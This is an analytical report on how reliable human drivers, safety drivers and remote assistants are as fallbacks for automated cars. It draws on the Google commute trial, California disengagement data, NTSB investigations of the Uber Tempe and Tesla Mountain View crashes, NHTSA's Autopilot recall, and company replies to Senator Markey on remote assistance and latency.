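But a car changes modes when conditions change. Level 3 in the Gothenburg study required clear lane markings and free-flowing traffic, so it ended where driving became harder. If perception also fails more often there, confusion and failure will tend to coincide. If she is confused during 20% of the failures, M rises to 44%, even if she is confused for only a few minutes a week. (The percentages are invented.)

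### Google's employees on the freeway

Drivers can also neglect their role even when they understand it. In autumn 2012 Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the development team for the freeway part of their commute. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, describes the trial in *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The employees merged onto the freeway by hand, settled into a lane and switched on the automation. They had signed a promise to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew they were on camera.

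Over the following weeks, the drivers reported that commuting had become less stressful and tiring. One woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But they also stopped paying attention. One turned round to search the back seat for his laptop while the car was travelling at 65 mph, or 145 metres every five seconds.

In 2017, Waymo showed reporters some of the footage of test users napping, putting on make-up and handling their phones at up to 56 mph, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017), which dates the filming to 2013. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company decided a couple of days after the nap to work only on technology that needed no human intervention. In a later account reported by Crider (2020), Krafcik said the company had warned participants that it would take the car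 away if they were not alert, and that it ended the project after a few weeks.

Waymo said it made its decision partly because people trust technology quickly once they see it work, and then find it difficult to "dip in and out" of driving. It said they also need time to take over safely, and may not understand the situation when they do. The company cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a government study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts and take control. It also wanted to serve people who cannot drive.

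The trial is better evidence against supervised automation than against Level 3. Google asked its employees to watch the road continuously, as a Level 2 driver must, and some of them didn't. That doesn't show they would have ignored a takeover request. The man looking for his laptop could have responded to a chime, though perhaps not within a few seconds, but he could hardly have noticed a stopped van without one. The napping driver might have failed at either task, but a Level 3 driver is not allowed to sleep. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, cites Reed's similar judgement that Level 3 cars are feasible to deploy, but that it is unrealistic to expect their drivers to stay alert and quickly regain an understanding of the situation.

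None of these accounts gives the number of participants or the share who stopped watching, so the trial cannot supply a value for M. Waymo also had a commercial reason to publicise a failure that supported its choice of product. On the other hand, these drivers had made a promise, knew about the cameras and could lose the car, so they had more reason to keep watching than an owner who drives alone with no camera.

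### What a driver monitor can measure

Google's staff could review video after the drive, but a car sold to the public has to assess the driver's attention while she is driving. One method is to measure steering torque, the twisting force of her hands on the wheel. If the torque stays too low for too long, the car reminds her to hold the wheel. *Driving Towards Inclusion* (2024), a review of accessibility in automated vehicles, describes steering-wheel sensors as an unreliable measure of engagement. It warns that they can add to confusion, since drivers may do other things while believing the car is in control.

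A camera aimed at the driver's face measures something closer to attention, namely the direction of her head or eyes. The two methods can disagree about the same driver:

| What the driver is doing | Likely result from steering torque | Likely result from an eye-tracking camera |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a phone with one hand pulling on the wheel | Engaged | Inattentive |
| Watching the road with both hands off the wheel | Disengaged | Attentive |
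| Sleeping with one hand hanging from the wheel | Engaged | Inattentive |
| Watching a stopped van and expecting the car to brake | Engaged, if she is holding the wheel | Attentive |

A camera is clearly better at detecting phone use and sleep. Neither sensor detects the problem in the last row, which resembles what happened in some of the test-track crashes. A monitor checks whether the driver is looking in the right direction, but the driver still has to detect the van.

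Gaze might also reveal mode confusion. *Driving Towards Inclusion* describes using older drivers' gaze to infer which mode they think the car is in. A driver who looks away for long stretches at Level 2 may believe she is at Level 3. If so, telling her the current mode would help more than reminding her to look up. But the camera would record much the same gaze if she knew the mode and was reading a text message.

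#### From glances to crashes

Fewer long glances away from the road do not mean proportionately fewer crashes. Suppose a driver looks away 20% of the time, misses every unannounced failure that occurs while she does so, and misses 25% of those that occur while she is watching. She misses 40% overall. If a camera system that issues reminders cuts the time she looks away to 5%, she still misses 29% of failures, because most of her remaining misses happen with her eyes on the road.

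The example assumes that reminders don't change how she behaves while she is watching. They might make her more alert, or they might convince her that the car will warn her whenever she needs to pay attention. The track experiment cannot show how many crashes its reminders prevented, because it had no comparable group of drivers who got no reminders and whose cars also failed to brake.

Crash records could show the benefit directly, but only with a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in the example, researchers would need about 300 crashes of the relevant kind, spread over equal mileage with and without the camera system. They would also have to separate the camera's effect from the effects of other differences between the cars. A carmaker that adds a camera in the same update as better braking software may see fewer crashes without learning which change was responsible.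 It could learn more by switching the reminders on for a random half of otherwise identical cars, but it would have to justify leaving the other half without them.

### What disengagement reports show about trained drivers

California requires companies that test automated vehicles with safety drivers to report their disengagements each year. Early reports also had to state how long the driver took to take manual control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). This gave researchers a rare collection of takeover times from public roads.

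Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) analysed data from testing between 2014 and 2017. According to a review by Liang and colleagues, the study included 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 12 metres in 0.83 seconds and 43 metres in 3.10 seconds.

Liang and colleagues' overall average of 1.14 seconds for test drivers comes from these data. It must give more weight to manufacturers with more cases, because four averages with those extremes could not have a simple mean that low. For the overall average to be 1.14 seconds, the slowest manufacturer can have contributed at most about one case in seven, so the average is a poor guide to how that manufacturer's drivers performed.

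Unlike the people in most takeover experiments, safety drivers are supposed to be watching the road already and have no other task to set aside. The 1.14-second figure therefore should not be used as the time that a commuter at Level 3 needs to take over. The nearly fourfold difference between manufacturers could reflect the drivers' training, the situations in which the automation disengaged, or different ways of deciding when a takeover begins and ends.

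The times also describe responses to a request, but drivers initiated more than 80% of disengagements in the California reports for 2014 to 2019, according to *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* from DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company. Some had become uncomfortable with what the car was doing. Safety drivers evidently notice problems without an alert, but a count of their interventions does not show what share of the problems they noticed.

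System-initiated disengagements declined as the cars covered more miles, while those initiated by drivers increased slightly. Thomas Wagner of DEKRA offers two explanations for the increase: confidence in the technology may have stagnated or fallen, or drivers may have come to understand its limits better. In either case, the number of disengagements depends on the driver's judgement as well as the car's performance.

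### Failures that leave no entry

Disengagement records omit failures that neither the car nor the safety driver notices. If the car hits something, the event belongs in a collision report, and there may be no takeover time to record. The 1,143 cases are all takeovers that happened, so they cannot be used to estimate how many should have happened but did not.

Disengagement counts can make a worse fleet look better. Two companies with identical cars might each have 100 unannounced failures in a year. One company's safety drivers catch 95 of them, and the other's catch 60. If no other disengagements occur, the first company reports 95 and the second reports 60. Anyone judging the software by these reports would conclude that the second company's cars fail 37% less often. Similarly, a company's count may fall from year to year because its software has improved or because its drivers have become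 complacent.

The gap also affects research into why automation fails. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses California's reports to build an initial classification of the causes of disengagements, as a first step towards defining the crash problem for these vehicles. Such a classification can include only causes that led a person or the software to end automated driving. It would under-represent low sun, for example, if glare made safety drivers miss the same vehicles that the cameras missed.

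A company could recover some of the missing cases from its own recordings. Its engineers would compare the objects the software listed with the objects that were there, then check whether the driver intervened when the two differed in a way that mattered. Counting the failures that drivers missed as well as those they caught would give an estimate of M for safety drivers. The engineers would need a second view of the road, such as radar, lidar or a later frame in which the van is visible, because they might also overlook the van if they had only a washed-out image.

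## Crash investigations of supervised automation

Disengagement reports omit failures that the safety driver never noticed, but crash investigators can sometimes reconstruct one in detail. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its ADS hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport crashes.

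### Tempe, second by second

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. Investigators used its logs and cameras to match the software's output with the driver's actions:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
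| 5.6 | Detects her about 107 metres ahead; classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object; predicts that it will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed stationary and then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
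| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible; withholds braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the driver has steered | Turns the wheel to the left |

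The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The alert came too late for the driver to use, so the failure was in effect unannounced.

#### The perception failure

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal assigned to that type of object. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to continue along that lane, while the goal of an unknown object was to stay where it was.

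Whenever an object's classification changed, however, the software discarded those earlier positions and treated the object as new. Herzberg's classification changed repeatedly, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people doing so.

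The ADS reported no sensor or system fault during the trip, so a monitor that checked only for broken or blinded sensors would have found nothing wrong.

#### Braking left to the driver

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or by increasing its braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, it waited one second before braking, which gave it time to check that the hazard was real and the driver time to take over. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake violently.

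The software did not alert the driver when the one-second wait began. If the car could still avoid the collision after the wait, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how the wait affected the impact speed. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the wait alone would have helped little. After the crash, Uber removed the wait and raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With both changes and the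 same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched these off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was assessing its own product, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-research centre, also recreated the crash on a track and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

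#### Where the driver was looking

While the car was moving on public roads, the safety driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, on the section of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled Uber's system, but its logs contain no input from her near the time of the crash.

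The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The shorter figure is counted from when the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, and allows about two seconds for stopping. This seems cautious, because a braking car covers less ground in two seconds than one travelling at a steady speed. A calculation from the distances in the report gives about 2.6 seconds.

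Herzberg should also have been visible. Four days later, at the same time of night, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in for her from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so this overstates how far away a driver would normally have seen her. The car's video, in which Herzberg appears only two seconds before impact, understates her visibility, because investigators found the road much better lit than it looked in the footage. Unlike the low-sun example, the scene that confused the software was probably not very difficult for a person.

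About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the same driver took control in three seconds. One event proves little, but it is consistent with the difference between R, the chance of failing after a takeover request, and M, the chance of missing an unannounced failure.

#### How Uber supervised its drivers

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a simpler tablet, and used the change to run more cars. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB concluded that a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties.

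Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber still identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash. She had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

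When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in its test cars and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited the cars to 25 mph.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

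### An ordinary customer in Mountain View

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. KQED identifies him as Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on his commute. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

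Huang's lane ran beside a left-hand exit lane, separated from it by a widening triangle of pavement with the barrier at its far end. When the car was 5.9 seconds and about 171 metres from the barrier, Autopilot steered left into the triangle. Two seconds later it no longer detected the car it had been following, so it began accelerating towards the 75 mph Huang had set. The car hit the barrier at 71 mph. Huang did not brake or steer, and the car did not warn him at any point in those six seconds.

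The software was following the wrong lane. Tesla's engineers thought it had briefly lost track of the lane lines, or had followed the left line of the triangle because it was clearer than the worn right one. The morning sun was well above the horizon, just left of the camera's line of sight. Investigators found that it caused only minor glare for a human and could not determine its effect on the camera. Forward collision warning and automatic braking did not activate because Tesla had not designed them to detect this kind of barrier.

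A game was the active application on Huang's phone, and his data use was consistent with playing it. The data did not show whether he was holding the phone, so NTSB concluded only that the game had "most likely" distracted him. The car detected no steering force from his hands during the last six seconds before the crash. But on a divided highway, at that speed and behind another car, it would wait three minutes before giving its first hands-off warning. Huang had received two visual warnings and one audible one earlier in the drive, but none in the last 15 minutes.

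A working barrier cushion would probably have saved Huang's life. A Toyota Prius had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, after entering the same triangle at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived. The state had not yet replaced the cushion. The earlier crash suggests that human drivers could misread the junction too, although the reason for that driver's error is unclear.

#### Two earlier rescues

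Huang had complained to family and a friend that Autopilot steered towards the barrier. Investigators searched 15 days of data from his morning commutes and found two similar events, on 27 February and 19 March. The data did not include GPS positions, but both events appeared to have happened near the same place. In both cases, his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

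Huang therefore knew that the car could fail and roughly where, so it is hard to blame the crash entirely on ignorance of Autopilot's limits. Practice with a particular failure also does not guarantee that a driver will catch the next one. Huang took over successfully on two mornings but failed to do so on a third, when he was probably playing a game.

Huang's crash was one of four involving Autopilot that the NTSB investigated between 2016 and 2019. In Williston and Delray Beach, Florida, drivers took no evasive action when a truck crossed the road ahead, and both died. In Culver City, California, the car in front changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck, and the Tesla then accelerated into the fire truck. The collision warning came about half a second before impact. The drivers were inattentive or distracted in all four cases, but the board also criticised Tesla for letting drivers disengage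 for long periods and use Autopilot outside the conditions it was designed for.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

NTSB can only recommend changes, while NHTSA can order recalls. In its report on Huang's death, the board called NHTSA's approach to automated vehicles "misguided" because the agency waited for problems to occur. NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot in 2021, upgraded it in 2022 (EA22-002), and closed it in April 2024.

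The agency reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the steering assistance, a form of mode confusion. In 145, it left the road in slippery conditions.

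The hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. These drivers had about as much time as participants in many takeover experiments, or more, but many did not brake or steer until the last moment, if at all. More time would not have helped them unless something had made them look up or convinced them that the car would not react.

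Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, although it disputed NHTSA's analysis. A software update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had continued to crash. The agency noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

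The agency has since begun investigating Full Self-Driving. Its inquiry into crashes in poor visibility, described earlier, was still open in July 2026. In October 2025 it opened a separate inquiry into reports of cars running red lights and entering opposing lanes, partly to establish whether drivers had received a warning or had enough time to intervene.

### Human error or a predictable result of design

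The safety driver in Tempe could easily have prevented the crash. Uber banned phone use, trained its drivers with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and told them to keep their hands and feet near the controls. The driver was rested and had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so a long, dull drive that evening cannot explain why she stopped watching. Herzberg would probably have lived if the driver had kept watching the road. Much the same is true of Huang, who knew about the junction and had the same duty to watch the road.

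The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, inadequate oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and attributed the driver's behaviour partly to her 73 uneventful trips.

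The case against Uber's design holds even if the driver was also at fault. Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe alone, and vigilance research had long shown that people are poor at monitoring reliable automation. Some drivers were bound to look away, and the company had already caught 18 using their phones. Whoever was at the wheel when the software failed, Uber could decide whether the car would brake, whether a second person would be on board and whether anyone would check the videos. All three safeguards were missing or weak in the car that crashed. Uber introduced most of the changes within nine months of the crash, so they were evidently feasible.

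The design argument is more useful for judging how dependable a human fallback is. M has to reflect the drivers a company actually has, including those who break the rules. If this driver's glances were typical of her work, roughly one failure in three would have begun while she was looking down. Punishing her may be fair, but it reduces M only if it makes other drivers more attentive. However, the word "predictable" can overstate what was known. From research available in 2018, a company could have predicted that some safety drivers would stop watching, but not how often they would do so or how many people would die as a result.

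### Successful rescues are missing

Crash investigators see the cases in which the human failed to prevent a crash, but rarely those in which the human succeeded. Suppose two groups of drivers each face 1,000 unannounced automation failures, and every failure a driver misses causes a crash. If the first group misses 1% and the second misses 50%, they have 10 and 500 crashes respectively. An investigator who examined ten crashes from each group could find inattentive drivers in all 20, and could not tell from them which group was better at catching failures.

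Crash files also exaggerate how inattentive drivers generally are. Imagine that drivers look away 10% of the time, miss every failure that occurs while they do so, and miss 2% of the others. Of 1,000 failures, they miss 100 while looking away and 18 while watching. Inattention then appears in 85% of the crashes, although the drivers were watching the road 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

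Investigators usually do not learn about successful corrections like Huang's two. Neither event caused damage, and investigators found them only because his later crash led them to search his data. Two rescues and one miss are far too few events to estimate his miss rate. They also come from a driver investigators studied because he had crashed, and the same search across all Tesla owners would probably find many more rescues per crash.

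The crash counts are also incomplete. Tesla learns about crashes mainly through the cars' data connections, usually when an airbag deploys, and NHTSA concluded that the company was not aware of all of them. NTSB had asked the agency to make manufacturers report crashes in a standard format, along with the miles driven with automation on. Those data would make it possible to calculate a crash rate, but estimating M would also require a count of the failures that drivers caught.

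Crash investigations are good evidence of how a rescue can fail. The Tempe report established that a car could detect a pedestrian for more than five seconds without warning its driver, and successful trips, however many, would not contradict that. The 211 frontal crashes in NHTSA's review show that lack of time cannot explain every failed rescue. But neither investigation shows what share of failures drivers catch.

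### Tesla's robotaxis with monitors on board

In June 2025, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in cars with an employee in the front passenger seat. Unlike Uber's safety driver, this monitor had no steering wheel or pedals, but could command the car to stop. Tesla also employed remote operators. When the service began using highways, Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat for those trips.

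NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that occur while an ADS is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. Tesla had reported seven crashes involving its Austin robotaxis by mid-October 2025. The published entries include the date, the car's speed, what it hit and any injuries, but in the reports released that year, Tesla withheld the description of what happened as confidential business information. Readers therefore could not tell whether a monitor had tried to intervene, intervened too late or had no chance to, for example because another driver had hit a stationary robotaxi.

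Even a complete crash rate would not show whether monitors help. In a hypothetical comparison, two fleets each drive 500,000 miles and have five crashes:

| | Dangerous software failures | Failures the monitors catch | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Fleet B | 100 | 95 | 5 |

Fleets A and B have the same crash rate, but only Fleet B depends heavily on its monitors. Removing the monitors would add one crash in Fleet A and 95 in Fleet B.

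Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without a monitor in January 2026. A simple before-and-after comparison would not establish whether the monitors had prevented crashes, because the company was updating its software during the same period and could choose which cars and routes to run without a monitor. Random assignment would be a better test, as with driver-monitoring cameras, but it would expose the public to whatever risk the monitors had been preventing.

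Tesla could learn more quickly from its own logs. Besides searching the recordings for missed errors, its engineers could replay each intervention in simulation to estimate whether the car would have crashed without it. The results would depend on how realistically the simulation modelled other road users, but they would cover crashes that drivers prevented as well as those that happened.

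## How remote assistance works, by the companies' own account

A driverless car with no monitor on board can get human help only remotely. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent questions about remote assistance to seven developers: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven had replied by late March. Their letters describe procedures in detail but give few performance figures.

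The companies disagree on what the job resembles. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, likens its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because its agents do not continuously watch any vehicle.

### One request from start to finish

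Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where the cones are set out in an unusual pattern. The ADS cannot tell which lane they close, so it sends that question to a remote centre but keeps control of the driving. While it waits, it continues or stops according to what its sensors detect. If the pattern becomes clear as the car gets closer, it no longer needs an answer.

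Waymo's system assigns each request to an available agent certified for that type of request. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software perceives, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The agent might simply say which lane is closed. For harder problems, the agent can suggest a lane or path for the car to take. The automated driving system compares the suggestion with the car's current surroundings, then follows, delays or rejects it. The agent then returns to a pool, and their next request may come from a different car.

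In one of Waymo's examples, a truck blocks a narrow street and the agent suggests a way to make room for it. The ADS waits because it has detected a cyclist about to enter the suggested path. When the road clears, the car backs up. The agent then proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. Even after an agent has given advice, the car may stop if the ADS calculates that stopping is safest. It can sometimes set off again by itself, but otherwise roadside staff may have to retrieve it by hand.

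According to Waymo's letter, the number of requests is a poor guide to how often the car is stuck. The ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers, and it sends some as an extra check even when it could confidently proceed. Others only require an agent to look inside and confirm that the car is empty or clean. Agents therefore answer the driving questions that the software could not resolve while it waited. Those scenes are probably harder than average for people too, because conditions such as low sun can mislead both a camera and a driver.

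Waymo also states that requests are not designed to help avoid collisions. If a child runs out while the car is waiting for an answer about the cones, the ADS has to brake by itself.

Motional and May Mobility give their agents a somewhat different task. Motional's letter describes a car that stops safely and sends the agent its plan along with the question. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents likewise approve or suggest choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Approving a plan is probably quicker than making one, but it can lead to automation bias. An agent shown a reasonable plan may look at the cones less carefully than one who has to say which lane is closed. Neither company reports how often its agents approve plans they should have rejected.

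### The seven companies compared

The table combines the letters with figures that some companies later gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the inquiry, includes those figures. Latency here means the time information takes to travel one way between vehicle and agent.

| Company | Advice or remote driving | Location of staff | Latency | Shift | If the link fails |
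|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advice only | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | Not given | 12 hours | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Advice only | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 6 h 55 min of active work | Not stated |
| Motional | Advice only | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent; 80 ms back | Not stated | Car moves to or keeps a safe position and stops |
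| Nuro | Advice only | United States, cities not stated | 200 ms | Not stated | Car comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advice; remote driving as a last resort | Austin; Palo Alto, California | Not given | Typically 7.5 hours of active work | Not stated |
| Waymo | Advice; unused tool for moving a stopped car | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | 9 hours in the examples given | Car keeps driving until it finds a place to pull over |
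| Zoox | Advice only | United States, cities not stated | Worst case 333 ms | Not stated | Car can pull over by itself |

Working conditions differ more between companies than job descriptions do. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, with lunch and other breaks. Research on vigilance is not direct evidence against the longer shift, because an agent who responds to requests does not have to detect rare events unprompted. But fatigue can impair judgement as well as detection, and an agent at the end of a night shift still has to assess an unfamiliar junction within seconds.

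Only Waymo employs agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a locally recognised licence and receive training in American road rules. Markey's office considers this inadequate because agents influence how vehicles behave on US roads. The objection is stronger when an agent's answer depends on a traffic rule that differs between countries than when the agent only has to judge whether a cardboard box is blocking the lane. Waymo reserves its most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police, for a specialised team in the United States.

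### Moving a car by remote control

Six of the companies say that their remote staff do not drive the cars, while Tesla says in its letter that its staff do in rare cases. A Tesla operator may take direct control as the "final escalation maneuver" after everything else has failed, for example to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take control only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and the system then caps its speed at 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla sets a stricter condition, allowing direct input to begin only from a standstill. The system also checks the connection quality and the car's health before accepting any command.

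Tesla's operators can also use a "nudge", which moves the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. This is harder to classify. Under the test Shi and colleagues propose, it is assistance if the ADS still plans the movement, and driving if the command goes straight to the controls.

The same ambiguity applies to a tool that Waymo has built for a car stranded in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to roll forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training and that no human can start driving its cars remotely. But fixed steering angles leave the ADS little to plan, so the tool looks rather like remote driving. The low speed probably matters more than whether the tool is called remote driving, because a car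 moves 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds at 2 mph, compared with 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph.

### Transmission time and waiting time

Markey asked each company for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a human begins to deal with it, and from the human's input until the vehicle acts. Most of the numbers he received measure only how long a signal takes to travel. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares the company's connection to "the blink of an eye". For the whole exchange, including the agent's time to look and respond, Waymo gives an average of "a matter of seconds" and no worst case.

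The human's part takes up most of that time. Suppose an agent needs ten seconds (an invented figure) to understand the scene and answer. At Waymo's median latency, the two transmissions add 0.3 seconds if the agent is in the US and 0.5 seconds if she is in the Philippines, so moving her from the Philippines to Arizona would shorten the exchange by about 2%. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 112 metres in ten seconds, so if it has not stopped, it may have passed the scene she was shown by the time her answer arrives.

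Markey's office argues that Waymo's figures undermine its claim that physical distance matters less than the network. Waymo's evidence is that its US centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. That does not show what happens across an ocean, and the extra 100 milliseconds suggest that distance has some effect. But the senator's report concedes that no research or federal standard has identified a latency that would make remote assistance dangerous. The waiting time of the slowest 1% of requests would be a better measure. Motional and Waymo use response times to assess their agents, so they presumably have the data.

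A median also doesn't show how long the worst delays are. May Mobility's latency is usually between 100 and 140 milliseconds, but its worst case is 500. The reported transmission times may also leave out delays from cameras, video compression and screens, since the companies do not say which of these they count.

### Why delay harms driving more than advice

Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation*, tested remote driving in a simulator with 28 people. They compared latencies of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds across several tasks, including parking, a double curve and a course marked by pylons. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises the results and reports that 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving. At 300 milliseconds, performance clearly deteriorated, especially among the pylons, though people could often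 cope with it in simple or slow tasks.

A remote driver turns the wheel, sees how the car responds, and adjusts. If the video is delayed, she sees no response at first and turns the wheel further, so the car swings too far and she has to steer back. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes this pattern of oversteering and repeated correction. At 50 km/h, a car also travels 4.2 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, so it is no longer where the video shows it.

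An agent who says which lane the cones close off makes no such corrections. The ADS steers using its own sensors, without waiting for her, and the cones will probably be in the same place a third of a second later. Her answer goes out of date only if the scene changes in a way that matters, as when the cyclist rode into the suggested path. Delay therefore does little harm to advice about something stationary. It does more harm to advice about a police officer's gestures or a bus about to close its doors, where the seconds the agent spends thinking are a bigger problem than the network delay.

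#### How much delay is too much for driving?

Markey's report cites Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. Their experiment is evidence that people drive worse at that latency, but it does not establish a threshold for danger. Neumeier's slides from the same year, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (2019), list a maximum of 250 milliseconds as a requirement and describe 300 as tolerable, based on a user study.

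Trautmannsheimer and colleagues studied longer delays. Twenty-five people each completed five simulated drives in front of three large screens, past hazards that included a rolling box, pedestrians getting off a bus and a railway barrier that kept opening and closing. Even in the best condition, a steering input took 413 milliseconds to show its effect on the screen, although the whole video system ran on one workstation with no mobile network. The researchers then added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay and compressed the video to different degrees.

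With the longer added delay, drivers reversed their steering more often, which fits the oversteering explanation. Their average speed did not fall significantly. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 7.6 times, so the study cannot establish whether crashes increased. The researchers regard heart measurements as the most sensitive sign of overload. That conclusion deserves little weight, because they report heart rate and the interval between beats rising together, which is impossible if both describe the same heartbeats. The experiment also had no low-latency condition, since its lowest latency was higher than the highest in Neumeier and colleagues' study.

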